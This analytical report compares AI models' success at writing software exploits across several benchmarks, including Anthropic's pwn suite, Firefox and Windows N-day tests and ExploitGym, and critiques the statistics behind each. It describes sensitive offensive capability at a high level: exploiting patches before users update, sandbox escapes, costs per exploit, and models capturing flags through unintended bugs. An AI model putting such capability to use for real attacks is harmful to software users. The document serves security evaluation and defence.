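Anthropic does not say which two tasks it dropped, which affects how to interpret Sonnet 4.6's score of 5 out of 7. If both were easy, only three easy tasks remained, and Sonnet 4.6 must have solved at least two medium or hard ones. If both were hard, it could have reached five by solving only the easy tasks, whereas Opus 4 solved four easy tasks and one medium one. Opus 4 would have scored between 3 and 5 on the same seven tasks, so the gain from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.6, nine months later, is between zero and two tasks.

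Anthropic also changed which version of a model it scored. In May 2025, it generally reported results for the final, released model. By November, for many of its tests of dangerous capabilities, it reported the highest score among versions from the training process. Picking the best of several versions raises a score somewhat even if the models are no better. Anthropic does not say whether it did this for the pwn tasks.

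### How little nine tasks can prove

The nine tasks are of interest mainly as a guide to how a model would do on pwn challenges in general. If one treats them as a random sample of such challenges, a Wilson interval gives the range of true solve rates that are compatible with the result. For an observed rate p on n tasks, the limits of the 95% interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

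This formula works better on small samples than the more familiar method of adding and subtracting two standard errors, which can produce limits below 0% or above 100%. For Opus 4, p is 5/9 and n is 9, which gives 54% plus or minus 27 points, or about 27% to 81%. The interval is about 12% to 65% for Sonnet 4 (3 of 9), 18% to 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (5 of 13), and 36% to 92% for Sonnet 4.6 (5 of 7). A constant true solve rate of 50% would lie inside all four intervals.

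The intervals overstate the uncertainty in the comparison between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Both models attempted the same nine tasks, so an unusually easy or hard selection would have affected both. A fairer method is to look only at the tasks that one model solved and the other did not. Opus 4 solved two more tasks than Sonnet 4. In the case most favourable to Opus 4, it solved everything that Sonnet 4 did plus two others. If the models were equally good, there would still be a 50% chance that the same model solved both of those two tasks.

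By the same reasoning, a model must solve at least six tasks that another failed to be clearly better at the usual 5% level, even if it also solves everything the other did. Six coin tosses all land the same way about 3% of the time, and five about 6%. Opus 4 had left only four of the nine tasks unsolved, so even a perfect score from its successor would not have been a clear improvement by this test. The suite was therefore too small to show further progress from May 2025 on.

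None of the changes between models in the table is larger than the noise. The rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 is from 5 of 13 to 5 of 9, on different tasks. Within one set of tasks, the largest possible gain is from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6. If Sonnet 4 had solved both of the dropped tasks, Sonnet 4.6 could have solved four more of the remaining seven than Sonnet 4 did. If gains and losses were equally likely, four changed results would all go in the same direction one time in eight.

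Anthropic's models clearly improved on its cyber suite as a whole. Sonnet 4.6 solved 45 of 49 challenges across the five categories, while Opus 4 had solved 31 of 58. Dropped tasks can't explain the whole improvement. Excluding the network category, which grew, Opus 4 solved 29 of 54 challenges. Even if it had failed all ten tasks that were later dropped, its rate on the rest would be 66%, against 91% for Sonnet 4.6. Binary exploitation probably improved too, but the size of that improvement can't be measured from the pwn results.

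These results are weak evidence that performance improved less on binary exploitation (pwn) than on other categories. Sonnet 4.6 solved every web, reverse-engineering and network challenge and missed only four tasks in the suite, two in cryptography and two in pwn. Pwn made up a seventh of the suite but half of the failures. If four failures were spread at random, two or more would fall in pwn about 9% of the time.

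Anthropic gave each model thirty attempts at each of nine tasks, or 270 attempts in total, but published only nine yes-or-no answers per model. It has argued that repeated runs better capture the behaviour of a motivated attacker, who would also keep trying. That is a good reason to run thirty attempts, but it doesn't explain why the pwn entries leave out the number of successes. Those counts would have shown whether newer models solved the same tasks more reliably.

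### Meta's native-code suite

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a private suite that is closer to a pure test of binary exploitation. The suite has 12 challenge templates (five easy, five medium and two hard), each involving a different exploitation primitive or a different way around a mitigation. Meta can generate many versions of a template by changing how the program lays out its stack, heap and global memory, so a solution with memorized addresses would fail. In most of the challenges, the model must exploit the flaw to run code on a remote system.

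Meta tested its own Code World Model, a relatively small model for programming, and three larger open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model had ten 15-minute attempts at every challenge and could use only Bash and Python.

| Model | Solved in at least one of ten attempts | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 1 of 12 | 1–35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 12 | 1–35% |
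| Qwen3-Coder | 2 of 12 | 5–45% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 12 | 5–45% |

None of the four models solved any of the seven medium and hard challenges in ten tries, so every solve was on an easy challenge. The one-task differences between the models are too small to be meaningful.

Meta's report is dated 11 May 2026, but Meta probably ran the tests in August or September 2025, a few months after Anthropic tested Opus 4. Meta says it ran them before releasing Code World Model in September 2025, and the newest comparison model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, came out in August 2025. The scores are not evidence about the models of 2026.

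Meta's results also provide little evidence about the strongest models of 2025, although Meta concludes from them that current frontier models struggle with complete exploits. Both companies ran Cybench. Meta's four models solved between 7 and 11 of 40 tasks in ten attempts, while Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 in thirty. The extra attempts explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. Opus 4 also solved 4 of 5 easy pwn tasks, compared with 1 or 2 of 5 for Meta's models, but these tasks came from two suites with different challenges, and "easy" may not mean the same thing in both.

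Meta names three main causes of failure: the models had trouble managing exploits that took several steps, they guessed instead of making enough use of debugging tools, and they could not develop techniques beyond those already widely documented. The first two match what Zhang and colleagues later found in POMA. Anthropic reported similar problems with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model struggled when a failed program gave no detailed report of where it had gone wrong, and it had difficulty deciding whether to pursue one approach or try others.

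Some of the failures may have had other causes. Meta acknowledges that the models might have done better with more tools. It also saw models, especially gpt-oss-120b, describe the steps of a solution in general terms without carrying them out, and it suspects that safety training was the cause. The 15-minute limit probably had little effect on these models' results, because Meta found almost no further successes beyond it. The same limit would be too short for stronger models, as Mythos Preview's results in ExploitGym show.

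### Why Anthropic stopped relying on the suite

Anthropic designed the pwn tasks to rule out danger, reasoning that a model that can't find and exploit flaws in small programs is unlikely to run attacks on its own or be of real help to experts. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card described a solve rate near 100% on easy and medium tasks as a minimum requirement for meaningful help, since real systems are more complex and better defended. Success therefore shows only that a model has met this minimum, so such a suite becomes less useful as models improve, even before they solve every task.

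Of the models with a published score in the table, only Sonnet 4.6 could have met this requirement. Its score of 5 of 7 would result from solving every remaining easy and medium task and failing both hard ones. Anthropic did not publish a split by difficulty, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the model met the requirement.

In August 2025, Anthropic narrowed its testing to challenges that its models had not yet saturated. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, it stopped treating the suite as a measure of progress. In the Sonnet 4.6 card later that month, Anthropic repeated that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". It said it was prioritizing harder evaluations and better monitoring for misuse. Its safety policy set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, so no decision about safeguards had depended on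 a particular pwn score.

The claim of saturation was broader than the evidence for it. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the Opus 4.6 card, cites the claim alongside the model's 66% score on CyberGym, which leaves about a third of the tasks unsolved. The pwn entry was not saturated either, since a model that Anthropic considered comparable scored 5 of 7 on it.

Sonnet 4.6 solved every task that Anthropic ran from Cybench, the public part of its suite, at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic counted those tasks in its categories, so the two pwn challenges that the model never solved must have been private. If any of the five pwn challenges it did solve came from Cybench, its solve rate on the private ones was below 71%.

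The two unsolved pwn tasks were too few to measure the next model's improvement, because even solving both could easily have been due to chance. Adding more challenges of the same kind would have reduced the noise, but Anthropic instead moved to testing models on flaws in real software, beginning with the Firefox browser.

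## Anthropic's exploit tests on Firefox and Windows bugs

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it generally. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of partners that maintain important software, for security work only. Anthropic said it restricted access mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and that its formal safety policy had not required the restriction. The exploitation scores it published that day come from tests on real software, including a browser.

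### The Firefox 147 benchmark

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for bugs and reported 112 to Mozilla, the browser's maker. All 112 were real. For the browser test, Anthropic then asked the model to write exploits for the bugs it had found. An exploit succeeded if it read and wrote a file on the target system, as an attacker's would. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

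Mozilla fixed the bugs in Firefox 148, and Anthropic turned the exercise into a repeatable benchmark on version 147. The model receives 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered, along with the crashes. It works in a container with SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, inside a harness that imitates the browser process that runs web pages. Each attempt starts from one category, but the model reviews all 50 and chooses which bug to try to exploit. Each category gets five attempts, for a total of 250.

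For full marks, the exploit must read a secret and copy it to another directory. JavaScript alone cannot do this, so success proves code execution. A crash that the model controls earns half a mark. The harness leaves out the browser's process sandbox and the other extra defences, so an exploit with full marks would give an attacker control of the part of Firefox that runs the page, but not yet of the user's computer.

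*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of registers, the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on. If these counts come from the 250 attempts that the system card describes, the model achieved code execution in 72% of attempts, only register control in 12%, and neither in 16%.

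Opus 4.6's two successes are a rate of 1% if "several hundred" means 200 attempts, and 0.4% if it means 500. The rate therefore rose at least seventyfold between the two models. Chance can't explain much of the gap, even though two is a small count. Two successes in 200 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%, and the increase from 3.6% would still be twentyfold.

The results being compared come from different versions of the test. Anthropic originally asked Opus 4.6 for an exploit focused on each bug, whereas the benchmark lets a model switch from its starting point to an easier one. That freedom should raise the score of any model that can recognise a good bug. It can't explain the whole gap, because Opus 4.6 was still far behind when Anthropic ran it on the finished benchmark.

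Memorized solutions are also an unlikely explanation. Opus 4.6 had only recently found the bugs, and Firefox 148 came out on 24 February 2026, the same day Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview.

### Four bugs behind 181 exploits

Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, and attempts that started from quite different crashes repeatedly converged on them as the best candidates. Mythos Preview used four distinct bugs to reach code execution, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably. The 250 attempts are therefore more like repeated tries at a few problems than 250 separate problems.

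The seventyfold rise is a gain in reliability on those few bugs. The number of bugs exploited rose from one to four, which is weak evidence by itself. By the coin-toss reasoning applied to Anthropic's pwn suite, even if the two models were equally good, there would be a one-in-four chance that the same model exploited all three extra bugs. Four may also understate how many bugs Mythos Preview could exploit, since a model that is free to choose can succeed without trying its third-best option.

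Anthropic repeated the test without the crashes from the two most-used bugs. It shows the scores for this version only in a chart, and reports that Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Opus 4.6 had rarely succeeded, so a model could beat it with a low success rate. Nearly all of the 181 exploits depended on the removed bugs, so the 72% rate may not hold for the others.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, scored higher with the two bugs removed. Based on a few of its logs, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 also recognised these bugs as the most promising but could not turn them into primitives. Without them, it explored the remaining bugs more deeply and had more success. If this is right, the earlier generation could already choose the correct bug and mainly lacked the ability to build a primitive from it. It would also mean that adding exploitable bugs to a benchmark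 can lower a model's score.

The browser tests ran without a sandbox, so their results may not fully carry over to a browser in normal use. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview once chained four vulnerabilities into a browser exploit that escaped both the page process and the operating system's sandbox. So far they have published only a cryptographic fingerprint of their browser exploits, and without a count of failed attempts, we can't calculate a success rate from this one case.

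Two other observations suggest that the sandbox would have stopped many attempts. Mozilla ran Mythos Preview over Firefox's source code and found 271 bugs that it fixed in Firefox 150, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026). Several bugs from this work were sandbox escapes, but a design change by Mozilla blocked all of the model's repeated attempts to escape by a route that had worked for outside researchers in earlier years. In a separate evaluation by external testers, an early version of the model could not find any new exploit in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

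### A thousand open-source projects

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test depends much less on a few bugs. OSS-Fuzz is a Google programme that continually tests open-source software by feeding it random inputs. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into the code. The model has to both find and exploit a bug. Anthropic grades the worst crash each run produces on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, a complete control-flow hijack.

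| Worst crash reached | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (each) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Crashes at the two lowest levels slightly more than doubled, while complete hijacks went from none to ten. If the models were equally good at hijacks, one of them would get all ten by chance about once in 500 times. The ten hijacks were on separate targets, so they are much stronger evidence of a broader ability than the Firefox results. All ten targets were also fully patched, so it is implausible that the model was recalling a write-up.

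Ten hijacks from 7,000 entry points is a solve rate of 0.14%, but this figure means little because most entry points may lead to no exploitable bug, and nobody knows how many do. Mythos Preview was run only once on each entry point, so it is also unclear whether it would reach the same ten hijacks again. A hijack is also one step short of code execution, which is the criterion in the Firefox benchmark.

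Carlini and colleagues also describe individual successes outside these benchmarks, including a Linux kernel exploit that took less than a day and cost less than $2,000 from start to finish. They chose these cases because they were interesting, so they show what the model can do at its best. In another case they describe, Mythos Preview found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines. The flaw lets a guest machine write into the host's memory, but the model could not produce a working exploit.

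### Exploits from published patches

In June 2026, Anthropic tested models on N-days, vulnerabilities that are publicly known and already patched. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. Users remain exposed until they install the update, a period known as the patch gap. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the work of turning a patch into an exploit a model can do alone.

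Xiao and colleagues began with 18 security patches for SpiderMonkey, 15 from Firefox 148 and three from Firefox 149. The model received the code changes, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and builds of the engine from before and after the fix. They withheld the regression test, which checks that the bug stays fixed and can reveal how to trigger it. The model had no internet access and could use up to three million tokens per attempt.

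The first task was to cause a crash in the vulnerable build but not in the patched one. Given three attempts per patch, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2 of the 18 patches, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. The second task was to achieve code execution starting from a successful crash, again with three attempts. The exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript cannot reach and had to fail on the patched build. Mythos Preview exploited 8 of the 18 bugs, Opus 4.8 exploited 2, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited 1 each. Opus 4.5 and the remaining model exploited none.

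Anthropic turned off the safeguards of its public models for this study, so the scores measure the models' ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Among these models, crashes rose from 2 with Opus 4.5 to 11 with Opus 4.8, but exploits rose only from 0 to 2.

This design fixes the main weakness of the Firefox 147 benchmark, because the model must work on the bug it receives. The eight exploits suggest that the earlier figure of four bugs understated Mythos Preview's breadth. However, the two Firefox tests are not fully independent. Some bugs may appear in both, because Mozilla fixed the benchmark's bugs in Firefox 148 and most of the 18 patches came from that release.

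Mythos Preview's eight of 18 is 44%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 25% to 66%. If those eight bugs included both of Opus 4.8's, Mythos Preview exploited six bugs that Opus 4.8 did not, and a split this uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If Opus 4.8 exploited one bug that Mythos Preview did not, the figure rises to 7%. The Firefox patches alone therefore barely separate the two models on code execution.

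A larger experiment measured reliability at the crash stage, with 50 attempts at each of the 18 patches. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 attempts on 7 patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. Xiao and colleagues did not repeat the exploitation stage 50 times, so the eight exploits are best-of-three results.

### Windows without the source code

Xiao and colleagues next tested exploits on the Windows kernel, the core of Microsoft's operating system, whose source code is not public. They chose 21 vulnerabilities that Microsoft patched in January and February 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the tested models. The model received what an attacker could have had on the day of the patch: the compiled files from before and after the fix, an approximate reconstruction of the source, a list of the changed functions and Microsoft's short public description.

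All 21 bugs let someone with an ordinary account on a machine gain more power over it. The model worked on a live copy of Windows Server 2025 as a user with few privileges. A full success meant reaching SYSTEM, the account with nearly complete control. The graders rebuilt each submission and ran it on a fresh machine. A language model then checked for cheating and for exploits that used a different bug.

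| Stage | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crash | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Firefox: code execution | 2 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Windows: crash | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Windows: SYSTEM privileges | 0 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each caused crashes for 13 of the 21 Windows bugs, but only Mythos Preview reached SYSTEM, which it did for 8 bugs. Eight differences in the same direction would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the Windows result is clearer than the Firefox result. Mythos Preview's success rate is still uncertain, with an interval of about 21% to 59%.

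On both systems, the two models perform similarly at the crash stage but differ widely in producing complete exploits. In several Windows attempts, Opus 4.8 gained the ability to read and write memory at addresses of its choice and found a way around address randomization, but it never combined these steps into a complete exploit. Its zero success rate on Windows is therefore a weak basis for forecasting, since a modest improvement in the last step could turn several of these attempts into successes.

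The Firefox figures come from a part of the browser without its outer defences. The Windows test addresses this limitation because an exploit had to get past the kernel's own mitigations to reach SYSTEM. But the attacker in this test starts with an account on the machine, whereas a browser attacker starts from a web page.

The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each. On Firefox, Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, counting only the fastest successful attempt at each bug. Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person could now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon, although their eight Firefox exploits took longer than that. Even 12 hours is short compared with the 19 days that typically passed between the publication of these Firefox fixes and the release that contained them.

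Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 bugs as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes for 13 of them, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that such ratings may need to change. The crashes are weak evidence for this because the ratings are about exploitation, not crashes. Mythos Preview also gained SYSTEM privileges through one bug rated unlikely to be exploited, which is stronger evidence.

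### GLM 5.3 and the complete browser

Anthropic both built the models and graded the exploits in all of these tests. On 29 October 2026, Ament, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI reported an outside result on Firefox for GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. The model is open-weight, so anyone can run it without supervision and remove its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, whereas Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's exploitation skills emerged from general improvements.

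Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. A Russian-language account, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), describes the set-up. The model received information about a particular browser version and access to the public code changes that followed it. It had to recognise which changes were security fixes, choose which bugs to use and build a complete attack. An attack counted as successful if it could read any file on a person's computer when they visited a web page.

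GLM 5.3 successfully exploited all six releases that Mozilla shipped between 17 September and 26 October, taking between 12 and 48 hours for each. The target was harder than the one in Anthropic's Firefox tests because the exploit had to escape the browser's sandbox.

In all six successful attacks, the model used the published fixes but also found and used the same undisclosed vulnerability to escape the sandbox. Mozilla fixed that vulnerability in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch AI had reported it. The 181 exploits in the Firefox 147 benchmark similarly share two bugs. The six successes show that the model could find the same escape repeatedly, but not that it would have found another if Mozilla had fixed this one earlier.

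Even so, the study confirms an important part of Anthropic's claim, that a model can turn published fixes into exploits before users have the update. The result does not depend on using Anthropic's models or graders, or on removing the browser's sandbox. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla took the result seriously enough to change how it releases fixes. Mozilla plans to stagger some fixes for different layers of defence, so that attackers are less likely to see clues to both halves of an exploit chain at once.

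Epoch AI's researchers also tried the same approach on Google's Chrome and failed after spending about $100,000, a hundred times the cost of one Firefox exploit. That failure limits how far the Firefox result generalizes, though a better model or a larger budget might succeed. Anthropic's tests of the GLM 5.3 family suggest that the outcome also depends on how much help the model gets. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash chained two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into an exploit for $20.40 of model use. People had supplied those flaws and spent 20 minutes assisting, while Epoch AI's set-up left the model to choose the bugs.

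Success on six of six releases also measures something different from Anthropic's 8 of 18. GLM 5.3 could look for the most useful fixes in each release, so its perfect record does not mean that it could exploit most of the bugs Mozilla patched. In Anthropic's internal binary-exploitation benchmark, Kumari reports, GLM 5.3 achieved a complete control-flow hijack in only 4 of 100 randomly selected tasks, and Opus 4.6 in none. That difference could be due to chance, and Anthropic is not a neutral tester because it competes with Z.ai.

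Epoch AI's result covers neither Opus 4.6 nor Mythos Preview, so it does not independently measure the improvement between them. The Windows results also lack an outside check. To confirm the size of the improvement Anthropic reported, outside researchers would need to give both models the same bugs and grade the exploits themselves.

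## ExploitGym and CyberBinGym: turning known bugs into code execution

ExploitGym, published in May 2026, comes closer to an outside comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. University researchers designed it, and both models attempted the same 898 real bugs. Opus 4.6 solved 15 and Mythos Preview solved 157. The comparison is still not fully independent. Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic ran these two models itself and that only a Claude-based judge checked the results. Epoch AI counts ExploitGym among the new cyber tests that are not yet saturated.

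### How ExploitGym works

The largest group has 520 bugs in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, such as the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 bugs are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel. All the bugs are public and patched. Some of the kernel bugs come from kernelCTF, a Google programme that collects working kernel exploits, so those are certainly exploitable. For many of the others, nobody has shown that an exploit is possible.

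For each bug, the model receives the source code, a description, the compiled program and an input that triggers the flaw. It has two hours and one attempt to turn that input into an exploit against a remote copy of the target. Each copy holds a random flag that the model can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. The V8 target is the engine's standalone shell, without the rest of Chrome. In the main run, the defences are off for all three groups.

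After a model captures a flag, a judge (an agent built on another language model) checks the log to see whether the exploit used the intended bug. To test the judges, two of the researchers labelled 58 successful runs by hand. The GPT-5.5 judge matched their labels on all 58 runs, and the Opus 4.6 judge matched on 56. In the other two, the Opus 4.6 judge credited an exploit that used an unrelated bug. If it made this error equally often on Anthropic's runs, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes were wrongly credited, too few to change any of the comparisons below.

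| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Flags through any bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 (17.5%) | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 (13.4%) | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 (6.0%) | 65 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 (1.7%) | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 (1.3%) | 18 |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 (0.8%) | 9 |
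| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 (0.4%) | 11 |

The cleanest comparison of two generations here is between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because Wang and colleagues ran both with the same scaffold and reasoning setting, and the versions are dated only seven weeks apart. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, but solving them all would have brought it to only 90 solves, well below GPT-5.5's 120. Longer attempts don't explain the gap either, since GPT-5.5 averaged 375 model calls (rounds of output) per task and GPT-5.4 averaged 444.

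Extra calls don't explain the tenfold gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview either, since both averaged just under 290 per task. Mythos Preview took longer, at 102 minutes per task compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. It was also the only model to receive an extra instruction file, which may have helped.

Mythos Preview solved 66 tasks that GPT-5.5 missed, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview missed. If the two models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 0.1% of the time. On the kernel tasks, however, GPT-5.5 solved 22 and Mythos Preview solved 12. A gap of that size would occur by chance between 0.2% and 12% of the time, depending on how many of those tasks both models solved.

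The three strongest models solved V8 tasks at about the same rate as tasks in ordinary programs. Mythos Preview solved 21% of each group, GPT-5.5 solved 15% of the V8 tasks and 14% of the ordinary programs, and GPT-5.4 solved 8% and 7%. These rates don't support Wang and colleagues' description of V8 as substantially harder. The models solved fewer V8 tasks mainly because that group is about a third of the size.

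Success rates are lower on the kernel, at 11% for GPT-5.5 and 6% for Mythos Preview. Wang and colleagues give several reasons. All processes share one kernel heap, so other activity disturbs the layout a model is trying to predict. Many kernel bugs also depend on timing that an attacker can't fully control, and a crashed kernel leaves little information about what went wrong. The kernel group could also contain more bugs that nobody can exploit.

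### Why Opus 4.7 scored below Opus 4.6

Opus 4.7, the newer model, solved fewer than half as many tasks as Opus 4.6 and captured a quarter as many flags. Both models averaged 102 calls on the tasks they solved. Over the whole benchmark, Opus 4.6 averaged 286 calls per task, while Opus 4.7, which often stopped early, averaged 54.

Stopping early saves money and is sometimes the right decision. Based on Wang and colleagues' cost estimates, each success cost about $1,300 with Opus 4.6 and about $440 with Opus 4.7. For the price of running Opus 4.6 once on every task, a tester could have run Opus 4.7 six times. Each model had only one try per task, so it is unknown whether six tries would have let Opus 4.7 match Opus 4.6's number of successes.

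Chance may also have contributed. A gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time if Opus 4.6 solved every task that Opus 4.7 did, and 13% of the time if the two models solved entirely different tasks.

A solve rate depends on both a model's skill and how long it keeps trying, and developers can change either in a new release. A rise in the score can therefore be misleading, so it helps to check the number of calls too. Judging by call counts, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview seem to have become more skilled, while Opus 4.7 seems mostly to have given up sooner.

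### Six hours instead of two

The two-hour limit cut off GPT-5.5 on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%, so Wang and colleagues ran their six-hour test. Opus 4.6 levelled off within 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview reached no clear plateau. The main results therefore understate Mythos Preview's ability more than Opus 4.6's.

The overlaps between the models' results imply that the two-hour runs solved 190 different tasks. Adding the six-hour runs raises the total to 239. Mythos Preview must have solved most of the 49 additional tasks, since Opus 4.6 solved only about 15 in all. If the six-hour runs were fresh attempts, some of these gains came from a second try rather than more time.

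### Solves through a different bug

Many models captured flags through a bug other than the one in the task. These made up 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 flags and 69 of Mythos Preview's 226. The two models are therefore close on total flags, but Mythos Preview leads by 157 to 120 on intended bugs. Progress also looks faster when measured by flags. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, flags more than tripled, while intended solves slightly more than doubled.

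Most often, the model found a nearby bug while studying the intended one and switched because the new bug gave it more control. Less often, it concluded that the intended bug was unexploitable and searched for another, usually by reading the source code and in a few cases by testing the program with large numbers of generated inputs. The targets are old versions of public software, so a model may also have learned about a bug from its training data.

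The flag count is the better measure of the danger to someone running an old version, because an attacker can use any bug that works. The intended count is better for measuring whether a model can exploit a particular bug, which defenders need to know when they judge how urgent a flaw is. Using the intended count also makes the task the same for every model.

### The effect of defences

Wang and colleagues repeated the solved tasks with defences that included address randomization for all three groups and stack canaries for ordinary programs. V8 also had its heap sandbox, which stops a corrupted object from giving direct access to memory outside V8's own region. For the kernel, they restricted a feature that lets ordinary processes reach more of the kernel's code.

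| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| The other four models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

With defences on, only the three strongest models solved any challenges, and Mythos Preview solved 5% of the benchmark. The models differed most on V8, where Mythos Preview still solved 45% of the challenges it had solved without defences, GPT-5.5 still solved 11%, and GPT-5.4 solved none of its 15.

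In one of those 15, GPT-5.4 started from an input that crashed V8's debug build, which has extra checks for developers, but was harmless in the normal build. The model found a way to trigger the same flaw in the normal build, then used it to read memory outside V8's heap and run code. With the defences on, it could no longer work out the addresses it needed, and the sandbox blocked the later steps.

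The drops in the table probably overstate the effect of the defences, because a model that solved a task once can fail on the next try even if nothing has changed. Wang and colleagues report no second run with the defences still off, which would have shown how many solves disappear by chance. They also did not repeat the tasks that a model had failed, some of which it might have solved on another attempt. The 45 and 21 are therefore not complete counts of the tasks the two models can solve with the defences on.

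### How many of the bugs are exploitable

With the defences off, 239 of the 898 bugs were solved in at least one run, so at least that many are exploitable. Mythos Preview solved 157, so its success rate on exploitable bugs is between 17.5%, if all 898 are exploitable, and 66%, if only those 239 are. Within V8, models did better on bugs that people had reported than on bugs that automated testing had found. Wang and colleagues say this is because automated testing often finds shallow crashes that are harder to exploit, which suggests that a fair number of the tasks are impossible.

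Unexploitable bugs lower every model's score but don't affect comparisons between models on the same tasks. They would make progress appear to stall if a future model solved every solvable task and stopped at, say, 60%. Scores near zero can hide partial progress, because a model that failed only at the last step scores the same as one that achieved nothing. ExploitBench's graded steps address this problem.

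### Later scores

OpenAI has reported ExploitGym results for most of its later models, but it changed the test conditions several times. As a result, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model from the summer of 2026, each have three different scores.

| Report | Model | Score | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, May | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | two hours, one attempt |
| OpenAI, June | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | none |
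| OpenAI, June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | none |
| OpenAI, July | GPT-5.5 | 15.1% | two hours, faster connection |
| OpenAI, July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9% | two hours, faster connection |
| OpenAI, July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.7% | six hours, faster connection |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | best result at any reasoning setting |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | best result at any reasoning setting |

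The June scores come from OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), which introduced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for approved security professionals. GPT-5.5's 25.95% is nearly twice its score in the original study. On 898 tasks, that would be 233 solves, much closer to the 210 flags it captured in that study than to its 120 intended solves. OpenAI may have counted flags captured through any bug or allowed more time. GPT-5.5-Cyber's lead over GPT-5.5 is also hard to attribute to skill alone, because OpenAI trained the model to refuse less as well as to be more capable.

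In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave the time limits. OpenAI ran the models through an internal connection that returned output faster than the public one. This let the models do more work in two hours, which may be why GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than in the original study. At two hours, GPT-5.5 scored 15.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.9%, an increase of about two thirds, though OpenAI wrote that Sol had almost doubled the score. The announcement's results table shows Sol's six-hour score next to GPT-5.5's two-hour score, which makes the improvement look even larger. Two smaller models in the series, Terra and Luna, scored 23.2% and 12.4%.

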